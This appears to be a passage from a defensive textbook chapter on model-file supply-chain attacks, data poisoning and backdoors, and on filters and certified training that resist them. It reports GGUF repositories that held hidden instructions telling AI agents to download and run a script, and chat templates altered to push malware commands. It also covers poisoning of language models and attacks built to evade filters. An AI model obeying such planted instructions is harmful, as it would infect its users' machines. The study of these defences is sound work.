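Model files store parameters, and some formats also store instructions for rebuilding the software objects around them. The best-known of these formats is pickle, used by the programming language Python. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DITTO* how Python works through a pickle file one instruction at a time. Some instructions import a function from the computer's software, and others call that function with values from the file. A legitimate file uses them to rebuild the layers of a network. A malicious file can import the function that runs operating-system commands and pass it the attacker's command, which runs while the file is opening, before the model makes any predictions.

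Safer file formats hold only data in a fixed layout. Safetensors stores a model's parameters. GGUF, which is popular for running language models on personal computers, also stores settings such as the chat template, the text pattern that software wraps around a user's messages before the model receives them.

| Download | What can run when the user opens it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
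| Pickle file | Functions that the file imports and calls | Parameters with a backdoor |
| Safetensors file | Nothing in the file | Parameters with a backdoor, or altered settings in separate files |
| GGUF file | Nothing in the file | Parameters with a backdoor, an altered chat template, or malware stored after the parameters |
| Any format with custom loading code | The custom code | Anything in the rows above |

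Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. All were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that publishers who switch to Safetensors often leave the old pickle file next to the new one. A user can then download the riskier copy by mistake. A safe format also doesn't help when the repository includes its own loading program. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) counted custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face models, or 1.74%.

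A hospital that has to use a pickle file can open it with a restricted loader, which allows only functions on an approved list. In one evaluation, such a loader rejected 51 of 252 harmless models. The hospital can instead use a scanner, which examines the file without opening it. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Staff will probably start ignoring alarms if a quarter of harmless files set them off. Qin and colleagues' own scanner follows how each imported function is used. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones, though attackers haven't yet had much chance to design files to evade it.

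### Malicious uploads to public repositories

Attackers had got past PickleScan by early 2025. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that the security firm ReversingLabs found two pickle-based models that gave an outsider control of any computer that opened them. Their makers had used an unusual compression format and deliberately broken the pickle data partway through. The malicious instructions came before the break, so they still ran, but PickleScan reported an error and did not detect them. The models had apparently been on Hugging Face for more than eight months. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the method than a real campaign.

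In May 2026, criminals impersonated OpenAI to spread malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details from text. The copy had a nearly identical description and a loading program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer believed someone had inflated the figure to make the repository look trustworthy. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

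Attackers now target data-only formats too. In November 2026 the security researcher Düzgün scanned 3.27 million Hugging Face repositories and found five malicious GGUF models, according to the Russian report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). In the campaign Düzgün studied most closely, the attackers had added a Windows program to the end of the model file, after the parameters, in a part that model software doesn't read. They had also changed the chat template so that the model began every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would extract and start the hidden program. Three other repositories contained hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script themselves.

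*免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃), a Hong Kong report on the same scan, adds that the attackers first offered clean files and changed the chat template on 26 November, after people had begun downloading them. Hugging Face removed the repositories three days later, after 2,807 downloads. This is a good argument for fixing versions, because a user who had stored the hash of the clean file and refused automatic updates wouldn't have received the altered template.

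The scan looked for particular tricks, so its count of five repositories out of 3.27 million doesn't show how many malicious models it missed. Criminals also use the site simply to advertise. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes 3,501 pages, most likely aimed at young players, that led visitors to password-stealing software. Datasets can carry malicious code as well. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) describes an intrusion into the company's own systems that began with a dataset containing malicious code, though the company found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models.

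All these attacks targeted computers and passwords. Researchers did not report that any of them altered parameters in a way that would make a classifier give wrong answers. Still, malware on a hospital's training machine could change labels or replace the finished model, so a file that runs code can also be used for poisoning.

### Model signing and bills of materials

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to sign models, developed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The method follows the same steps as the X-ray example. Software hashes every file in the model, including parameters and settings, and lists the hashes in a manifest. The publisher signs the manifest with Sigstore or with an ordinary key. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the method works with any model format.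 Because the hashes cover every byte, checking them would reveal a program added to the end of a signed GGUF file, even though model software never reads that part.

The user has to specify whose signature to expect. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have put a valid signature on their own repository, and only a check that required OpenAI's identity would have rejected it.

A bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the base model, datasets, software libraries and versions. If researchers later find that a public dataset contains poisoned images, a carmaker with complete lists can look up which of its sign recognisers used it. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. Neither format by itself proves that the entries are true, as Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. CoSAI recommends that suppliers sign such statements,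 so that a customer at least knows who made a false one.

Nobody seems to have counted what share of public models are signed in 2026. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. According to OpenSSF, Google has worked with the model-sharing site Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. For a rough comparison, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion recorded changes to software source code, where developers have had signing tools for much longer. Bills of materials for AI are at an earlier stage, and NCSC-NZ still described them as emerging in March 2026.

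A signature is also useless if it covers a different file from the one people run. Many users download a language model in a quantized version, which stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. Someone other than the original developer usually makes this version, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could repeat the conversion and get an identical file. They examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026, and none recorded all the details of the software environment needed to do this.

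Liu and Tsai then tried the conversion for four repositories that disclosed more than most. They couldn't reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published details alone. After supplying two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly. So the problem is mostly missing records, which publishers could easily supply. Until they do, a bank that needs a quantized model could make its own from the signed original.

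### False records with valid signatures

A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since a particular person or organisation signed it, but not that the file was sound when it was signed. Similarly, NCSC-NZ points out that a matching hash can't reveal changes made to a dataset before it was published. If an attacker buys a lapsed domain that hosted some of a dataset's pictures and replaces them before the publisher computes the hashes, every later user will receive the attacker's pictures and the hash check will succeed.

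A hospital insider can corrupt training data without altering a stored file. Suppose someone who writes X-ray reports as part of their job enters "no sign of pneumonia" for 50 patients who have it. The labelling software reads the reports and labels those 50 X-rays as free of pneumonia. The data manager has no reason to look again at 5,000 images and signs the manifest. The controls now protect the false labels from alteration along with the true ones, so on Friday all 10,000 hashes match and training goes ahead.

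A dishonest supplier can train a backdoor into a model and then sign the result. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends so that nobody can swap it before publication, but this doesn't help when the attacker does the training. In card fraud, there may be no false record, because the bank's log correctly describes the thief's small test purchases.

The hospital can still make the insider's job harder. If everyone signs their own entries, the log ties each false report to a person, which raises the risk of getting caught and lets investigators check that person's other records. If a second radiologist has to confirm each label before it enters the signed version, the insider needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. The hospital can also cap the number of training labels that depend on any one person, which limits how many false records a single insider can plant. It still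 has to screen the contents of the data for false records that pass these controls, and test even validly signed models for backdoors.

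## Screening training data for planted records

The 50 false pneumonia reports pass every signature check, so the hospital can find them only by examining the records themselves. Screening means searching a dataset for possible planted records, then removing them or passing them to a person for review. A filter's catch rate is the share of poisoned records it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean records it flags. Starting with the checks that need the least computation makes sense, since some of the later ones require training a whole model.

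### Duplicates, impossible values and doubtful labels

A program can reject planted records that break simple rules, such as a payment dated before the bank issued the card or an X-ray of a size that no scanner in the hospital produces. It can also look for copies, because an attacker may repeat a record to strengthen its effect. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, but a perceptual hash, which changes little when a picture changes little, also finds near-copies. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reports that the developers of the image model DINOv2 shrank a pool of about 1.2 billion web pictures by 10–20% by removing near-copies. They did this to make the collection more varied, not to catch attackers. A search for copies would miss an attacker who puts the same small mark on 250 different X-rays, because the X-rays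 still differ from one another.

The next step is to check labels. A second radiologist can read a sample of the X-rays without seeing the original reports, and the hospital can investigate any disagreements. This check is the most likely to expose the insider's 50 false reports. It is much less effective when the attacker changes the image and leaves the label correct. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such images.

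Software can look for doubtful labels by training a model briefly and flagging the records with the highest loss, since false labels should be harder to learn. This often fails with language models because planted answers can be easy to learn. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a test with 10,000 training examples, 1% of them poisoned. Deleting the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as deleting half at random would. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoned examples had lower losses than clean ones on all three datasets tested. Deleting the records with the lowest loss would have worked there, but a defender who didn't know the attack would have had no reason to try it.

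A nearest-neighbour check compares each record's label with the labels of the records most like it. Raw pixels are a poor measure of likeness, so the software compares representations, the lists of numbers that one of a network's later layers computes from each input. A method called Deep k-NN flags a record if its label differs from the most common label among its *k* nearest neighbours. For example, it would flag an X-ray labelled healthy if most of its neighbours were labelled pneumonia. Han and colleagues tried the method on 50,000 pictures, 500 of which an attacker had altered without changing their labels. The method found between 19 and 219 of the altered pictures on average, depending on the attack.

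### Spectral signatures

A backdoor can leave a trace that no single record shows. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that poisoned records often shift a class's representations in a common direction. Their method uses that shift to find them:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take the $n$ records with one label and compute the representation $R(x_i)$ of each.
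3. Calculate the mean representation $\hat{R}$ and subtract it from each one.
4. Find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that holds them.
5. Score each record by its squared projection onto that direction:

$$s_i = \left((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v\right)^2$$

6. Remove the records with the highest scores. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned records they think the class could contain.
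7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining records.

Suppose 5% of a class is poisoned, and the centre of the poisoned group lies 10 units from the centre of the clean group along $v$. The mean of the whole class is then 0.5 units from the clean centre and 9.5 units from the poisoned centre. Ignoring the spread within each group, a typical clean record scores about 0.25 and a poisoned one about 90.

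That spread can hide the difference. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the groups if

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the centres of the clean and poisoned groups, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class (less than half), and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. "Separates" means that some cut-off leaves fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of each group on the wrong side. The reason is that the gap between the groups adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2$ to the variation along the line joining them. If that is large compared with the ordinary variation, $v$ points roughly along the line. With 5% poisoning, the centres must be about 11$\sigma$ apart for the guarantee to hold, and with 0.1% about 77$\sigma$. The method can work at smaller distances, but a small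 number of poisoned records in a large class is harder to find.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a public collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, such as birds and cars. They added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one class of 5,000. In most runs the filter removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst case it missed 57 of 250 poisoned pictures, which were aeroplanes labelled as birds, but after retraining the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. The same calculation on raw pixels found nothing, so the method depends on the network having learned to respond to the trigger. With a limit of 500 poisoned pictures per class, the filter also wastes at least 7,000 clean pictures, because it removes 750 from each of the ten classes and at most 500 of those 7,500 are poisoned.

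*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives two likely reasons why a network represents poisoned records differently from clean ones. The network has to respond to the trigger strongly enough to override everything else in the picture, and it may learn the trigger as a shortcut largely unrelated to the ordinary task.

Poisoned records are hard to distinguish from clean ones when their representations resemble those of the class they have joined. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the researchers gave a filter the class that contained the 100 poisoned images and let it flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned ones. Program code is also difficult to screen. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) notes that code varies more than pictures do and that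 a backdoor's effect may be spread over several directions in the representations.

Spectral signatures can also fail when too much of a class is poisoned. Tamang tested them on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training pictures poisoned, alongside activation clustering, which splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one if it is small enough. Clustering caught nothing, and the spectral scores were barely better than chance, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. All the poisoned pictures were in one class and made up half of it. Tamang's clustering program does not flag any group larger than 35% of its class, which probably explains why it caught nothing. Tamang does not explain why the spectral scores failed, but the arithmetic above suggests a reason. When half the class is poisoned, the mean lies midway between the clean and poisoned pictures, so both get similar scores.

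### Comparison with a small verified set

A team can also compare the dataset with a few records that experts have checked thoroughly. Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, uses both clean and poisoned examples. For CIFAR-10 they used 22 pictures: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisoned ones. A network trained on a different collection of pictures computes the representations, so the poison has no influence on them. SAGE then gives each training picture $i$ a score between 0 and 1:

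$$p_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}_{ij}}}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}_{ij}$ is the similarity between picture $i$ and verified picture $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if picture $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant $\tau$ sets how much more the closest matches count. SAGE removes every picture that scores 0.5 or more.

SAGE found on average between 480 and 500 of the 500 poisoned pictures when tested against three attacks that keep labels correct and use no trigger. It removed 769 to 995 pictures in total, of which between a third and a half were clean. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials, compared with 15–100% without a filter. Part of that drop may come from differences between the filtered and unfiltered models other than their data, because when Han and colleagues trained models from scratch, accuracy fell by about five points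 even after Deep k-NN had removed fewer than 0.5% of the pictures.

SAGE did less well on other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned pictures. For four backdoors on CIFAR-10, it lowered the attack success rate from 90–94% to 13–46%. Choosing the clean examples at random, without balancing the classes, raised the number of clean pictures removed from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. Han and colleagues didn't test the method on medical images and warn that it may work less well there. A hospital that has never investigated an attack also won't have confirmed poisoned X-rays for SAGE to use.

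A filter that needs only clean examples would suit that hospital better. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, rebuild each record's representation as closely as possible from a weighted mix of verified clean records in the same class. They subtract the rebuilt version from the original and check whether the remainders in any class share an unusually strong shift. If they do, the method removes the records in that class that are shifted far in that direction. It assumes that the attacker has targeted a single class. It uses 30 verified pictures per class, which comes to 300 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, and those pictures must be clean. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which one poisoned picture among 100 supposedly clean ones made another filter perform worse than random selection.

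### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 records, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter has a catch rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags about 238 poisoned records and 9,998 of the 999,750 clean ones. That makes about 10,235 flagged records, of which only 2.3% are poisoned. In general, the poisoned share of the flagged records is

$$\frac{c\,\pi}{c\,\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

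where $c$ is the catch rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the poisoned share of the whole dataset. If $\pi$ is tiny, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. Expecting 95% of the alarms to be right is an example of the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces back to research from 1980. The table shows the same filter on datasets of 1,000,000 records with different amounts of poison.

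| Poisoned records | Records flagged | Share of flagged records that are poisoned | Poisoned records left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10,235 | 2.3% | 12 or 13 |
| 1,000 | 10,940 | 8.7% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 19,400 | 49% | 500 |
| 50,000 | 57,000 | 83% | 2,500 |

Researchers often test filters on data that is 1% to 10% poisoned, as in the last two rows, so a filter's alarms are likely to be much less reliable in practice than in a published test.

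The team then has to decide what to do with 10,235 suspicious records. Reviewing them at one a minute would take about 170 hours. Deleting them all would remove only 1% of the data, but filters tend to flag unusual records, which might include most of the X-rays that show a rare disease. For a hospital with 5,000 X-rays and 50 false labels, the same filter would flag about 97 images, half of them correctly, and a radiologist could check those in an afternoon.

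The team can't tell from the catch rate alone whether the remaining poison is dangerous. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor and 100 did not, so the 13 left after a filter catches 95% of 250 would probably have no effect there. But if an attacker plants 5,000 documents, a filter with the same catch rate leaves 250. An attacker who needs $k$ records to get past a filter with catch rate $c$ has to plant $k/(1-c)$, which is 20 times as many at 95%. Having to plant so many records would deter the fraud gang more than the hospital insider.

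Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *GradSentry* that even a few remaining poisoned examples may keep a backdoor working. In their tests, however, a competing filter missed about 11% of the poisoned examples in one dataset, and the retrained model still had no working backdoor. Since the number of poisoned records needed to create a backdoor varies between attacks, a team should estimate how many could remain and compare that with the smallest number known to work on a similar model. Training methods that limit the influence of any small group of records can make some of the remaining poison harmless.

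### Results for images, text and tables

Filters have worked best on images. Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other filters on up to twelve attacks and three image collections. On every collection, each of the other eight caught less than 80% of the poison from at least one attack. Even SPECTRE, a stronger version of spectral signatures, did so, although the researchers gave it the poisoned class and the number of poisoned images to look for. On Tamang's small X-rays, activation clustering caught at least 99.5% of the poison on average, but he tested only one simple trigger, a white square.

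*TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter that caught at least 90% of the poisoned records in each of 19 datasets of captioned pictures. Three other filters caught an average of 47%, 37% and 7%.

Text is harder to screen. One common filter flags text with high perplexity, on the assumption that planted text reads oddly, but the poisoned inputs in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* were more predictable than the clean ones. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on a dataset with about 2% poisoned examples. Most of the settings tried detected none of them.

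Zhao and colleagues had more success with a method called GradSentry, which looks at gradients. A record's gradient is the change that training on it would make to the model's parameters. Training on a poisoned example teaches the model the trigger as well as the normal task, so the gradients of poisoned examples tend to spread over more directions than those of clean ones. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in 16 tests covering four question-answering datasets and four attacks. However, its scores on one dataset, WebQA, imply that it also flagged 8–10% of the clean examples. At a false-alarm rate of 9%, screening a million records, 250 of them poisoned, would produce about 90,000 alarms, of which 0.3% would be correct.

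Screening has the weakest results on tables of numbers and categories, the kind of data a fraud scorer uses. *CatBack* (2025) reports a test of two standard outlier detectors on census records, 2% of them poisoned. Isolation Forest flags records that a few random splits can separate from the rest, and DBSCAN flags records outside any dense group. DBSCAN flagged a larger share of the clean records than of the poisoned ones. Banks commonly use both methods to look for unusual payments, but an attacker can design poisoned records to look ordinary.

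| Data | Filter | Tested by | Poison caught | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures, average of twelve attacks | SCR | Yang and colleagues | 99.7% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures, average of twelve attacks | SPECTRE | Yang and colleagues | 86.0% | 3.1% |
| Chest X-rays, 10% poisoned | Activation clustering | Tamang | 99.5% | 0% |
| WebQA questions and answers | GradSentry | Zhao and colleagues | 100% | About 8–10% |
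| MMLU exam questions | High perplexity | *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | 2.8% | Up to 5% |
| Census records | Isolation Forest | *CatBack* | 0% | 2% |
| Census records | DBSCAN | *CatBack* | 18% | 56% |

### Attackers who know the filter

No one can tell from the data alone whether a pattern is malicious. A small metal letter in the corner of many X-rays could be a trigger, or it could be how one hospital's technicians mark the patient's left side. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every filter therefore has to rely on some assumption about the attack or the data. Spectral signatures rely on poisoned records sharing a direction, and SAGE relies on unknown poison resembling the confirmed examples. An attacker who knows which assumption a filter relies on can try to plant records that violate it.

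*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, 2018) presented three attacks designed to evade filters based on nearest neighbours, training loss and singular vectors. All three evaded the filters, while many earlier attacks, designed without filters in mind, failed against the same defences. A filter tested only on the earlier attacks would have looked much safer than it was.

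Qi and colleagues later showed that an informed attacker can suppress the separation between poisoned and clean records that spectral signatures and clustering rely on. Yang and colleagues included one such attack in their comparison. On CIFAR-10, a 2025 filter called FLARE caught 98% of the poison from an ordinary blended trigger but only 1% from the version designed to avoid separation. SCR caught nearly all the poison from both. Han and colleagues haven't yet tested SAGE against attackers who know how it works, but suggest that more varied poisoned pictures might weaken it.

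A hospital or bank can test a filter on a copy of its own data. One person who knows the filter and its settings plants a known number of records, and another runs the filter and counts how many planted records remain. They should also run the filter several times on data they believe to be clean, because the number of false alarms can vary between runs. In Tamang's five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, clustering flagged 1,731 pictures in one run, 1,499 in another and none in the other three. A proof would be stronger than a test, and *RPP* (2026) proposes a filter with certified detection, but a certificate holds only for attacks that meet its stated conditions.

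In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe a way of poisoning language-model training data that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. They recommend also examining the model's internal workings and auditing it after training. In their tests, audits sometimes revealed that an attack had taken place, but worked less well on models with a backdoor.

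## Training so that a few bad records cannot change the result

Some planted records are likely to get past any filter. Robust training changes how a model learns so that a few bad records have little or no effect on its answers. Developers can ignore or give less weight to records that the model fits badly, split the data among many models that vote, or use differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can influence the parameters. With voting and private training, developers can also prove a limit on the effect of any attack that uses up to a stated number of records.

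### Ignoring records that fit badly

Trimmed training is based on the idea that planted records are inconsistent with the rest of the data. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 records and the developer thinks at most 50 are planted.

1. Train a model on 4,950 records picked at random.
2. Compute the model's loss on all 5,000 records.
3. Keep the 4,950 records with the lowest loss and train again on those.
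4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the selection stops changing.

Deleting high-loss records in a single pass relies on a model that the poisoned records have already influenced. Repeating the training and filtering may give each new model cleaner data than the one before.

Down-weighting keeps every record but limits how hard it can pull on the parameters. When a model predicts a number, such as a price, developers usually minimise the square of the error $r$, so an error of 10 pulls ten times as hard as an error of 1. The Huber loss, which dates from 1964, is squared only up to a chosen limit $d$:

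$$\ell(r)=\begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}r^2 & \text{if } |r|\le d\\ d\left(|r|-\tfrac{1}{2}d\right) & \text{if } |r|>d\end{cases}$$

With $d = 1$, an error of 10 influences the fit no more than an error of 1. A related method, SEVER, finds the direction in which the records' gradients vary most and discards records whose gradients lie far along it, much as spectral signatures do with representations.

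These methods fail when planted records have low losses, as some backdoor examples do.

### Failures on numerical predictions

In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that balances damage against concealment by keeping the planted records close to the genuine ones. They used four public datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of household appliances. For each defence, they compared the model's error on test data with that of an undefended model.

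When the attack put the most weight on concealment, most of the defences made the predictions worse than having no defence. The first three defences tested were the Huber loss, SEVER and TRIM (a form of trimmed training). Even against an attacker who cared only about damage, some defences helped only while planted records made up less than about 15% of the data. The results were worse for neural networks than for simple linear models.

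Trimming fails here because many planted records, each only slightly wrong, gradually move the model towards themselves. Once it has moved far enough, the genuine records have larger errors than the planted ones, so trimming removes the genuine records. In one small constructed example, TRIM rejected several genuine points and none of the planted ones, and the resulting line was further from the truth than the line fitted without a defence.

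Most of these defences also require the defender to know what share of the data is poisoned, which a real defender doesn't. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a method, BayesClean, that doesn't need this figure. It fits a model that gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction, and rejects records that fall too far outside the range. Poison that conflicts with the genuine data widens the range, so the method is less likely to discard good records. It did better than most of the other defences when more than 20–30% of the data was poisoned.

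Those shares are very large, and the well-hidden attacks did less damage than the obvious ones. The attacker also knew the training data and the model. The results matter most for sensor data, because a flaw in a common device could let an attacker control many of them with little extra effort. Anyone who uses trimming on such data should compare it with ordinary training on a small set of trusted records, since trimming may do harm.

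### Splitting the data among models that vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a defence that doesn't have to tell good records from bad ones. For 250 models, it works like this:

1. Compute a number from each record's own contents, divide it by 250, and use the remainder to decide which model gets the record. For pictures, Levine and Feizi simply added up the pixel values.
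2. Train each model only on its own share of the records, with a fixed order and a fixed starting point for the random numbers.
3. Give each new input to all 250 models and count their votes.
4. Return the answer with the most votes. If there is a tie, return the answer that comes first in a fixed list.

An attacker who inserts or deletes one record can change at most one of the 250 models' votes. The record's contents determine which model trains on it, and no other record moves to a different model. The other 249 models train on the same data in the same order with the same random numbers, so they and their votes stay the same.

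In the worst case for the defender, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If $n_c$ models vote for the winning answer $c$ and $n_{c'}$ for another answer $c'$, the result is certain to survive

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + t_{c'}\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions. Here $t_{c'}$ is 1 if $c'$ would win a tie against $c$ and 0 if it would lose, and the brackets mean rounding down.

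If 160 models vote "pneumonia" for an X-ray, 60 vote "healthy" and 30 vote for other findings, 49 changes could at worst make the count 111 to 109, and pneumonia would still win. A 50th change could tie the vote at 110 each, in which case the finding that comes first in the list wins. A 51st could put "healthy" ahead by 111 to 109. The result is therefore safe against 50 changes if pneumonia is listed before "healthy", and against 49 if it is listed after.

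A replaced record counts as two changes, because the attacker deletes the old record from one model's share and may insert the new one into another's. The same vote therefore withstands only 24 or 25 replacements. If the attacker can change labels but not images, the hospital can assign X-rays to models by image alone. A mislabeled X-ray then stays in the same model's share and counts as one change, so the 50 false pneumonia labels from the earlier example would be right at the limit.

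The hospital can use this result without having a clean dataset. If models trained on the suspect data vote 160 to 60, any dataset within 49 changes of it gives the same answer. That includes the clean dataset if the attacker made no more than 49 changes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the proof also covers backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't make models trained on clean data give the wrong answer. For a marked X-ray, the guarantee depends on the votes the models cast on the marked image.

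Anything the models share can invalidate the argument. Levine and Feizi had to correct borrowed code that scaled each picture using averages from the whole training set, because those averages would have let a single record affect every model.

### What the vote costs in accuracy

Each of the 250 models learns from 1/250 of the data, or 200 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for CIFAR-10 and for a collection of 39,209 pictures of German traffic signs. The last column shows the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test pictures were still certain to be classified correctly.

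| Data | Models | Pictures per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Ordinary networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 commonly get more than 90% right, so the accuracy of a vote of 250 models is well over 30 percentage points lower. The vote also protects against fewer changes to the training data than a vote of 50. With $k$ models the lead can't exceed $k$ votes, so no result can survive more than $k/2$ changes, and adding models raises that limit. But models trained on too little data disagree with each other, which shrinks the lead. A hospital with 5,000 X-rays would give each of 250 models only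 20 images.

Much less accuracy is lost when the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share a network that has learned general features from the unlabelled images, and each uses its own share of the labels only for a simple final step. With 1,000 models, this version was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, and its guarantee covered 392 false labels. On traffic signs, 400 models were 95.8% accurate, and the guarantee covered 176. This version suits a hospital whose images come straight from the scanner and whose labels come from reports that staff can falsify. The guarantee does not apply if the attacker can also alter the images.

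*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by giving each record to several models in a fixed pattern. Each planted record then reaches more models, but each model learns from more data, and the guarantee can become stronger.

### Limiting each record's influence with differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to stop people from learning about individuals from a statistic or a model computed from their data. It requires that adding or removing one record makes little difference to the result. A training method $M$ that uses random numbers has this property at level $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and any set of outcomes $B$,

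$$P[M(D)\in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D')\in B]$$

An outcome can be anything about the finished model, including "it reads this X-ray as healthy". A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stronger guarantee. To get it, developers change the usual training loop:

1. Pick a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute each record's gradient separately.
3. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, so that no record can push harder than that.
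4. Add up the gradients, and add random noise large enough to hide the contribution of any one record.
5. Adjust the parameters, repeat, and keep count of how much privacy all the steps have used up.

The definition limits the effect of inserting or deleting one record, and applying it $k$ times gives a limit for $k$ such changes. Each change multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $k$ changes multiply it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

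Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and that training on clean data produces a model that misreads a certain X-ray in 1% of runs. Ten planted records can raise that by a factor of at most $e^{1} \approx 2.7$, to 2.7%. With 39 planted records the limit is just under 50%, so most of the models would still read the X-ray correctly if the hospital trained the model many times. From 47 records on, the limit is above 100% and provides no guarantee. For 250 records the factor is $e^{25}$, or about 7 × 10<sup>10</sup>.

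If the bound is useless, this calculation can't rule out the attack, though the attack may still fail. But $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is already strict. Adding less noise can make the model more accurate, but it raises $\varepsilon$, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the bound for ten records is a factor of about 22,000. Practical methods also allow a small extra probability beyond the stated factor, written $\delta$, which grows with the number of records too.

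*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives larger guarantees from the same training than earlier privacy-based work did. Its calculation uses every pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ that holds for a training method, and accounts for $k$ changed records directly instead of applying the one-record bound $k$ times. The guarantees can also cover a trigger on the input. Obtaining a certificate still requires training many models to estimate how often each answer occurs.

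### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

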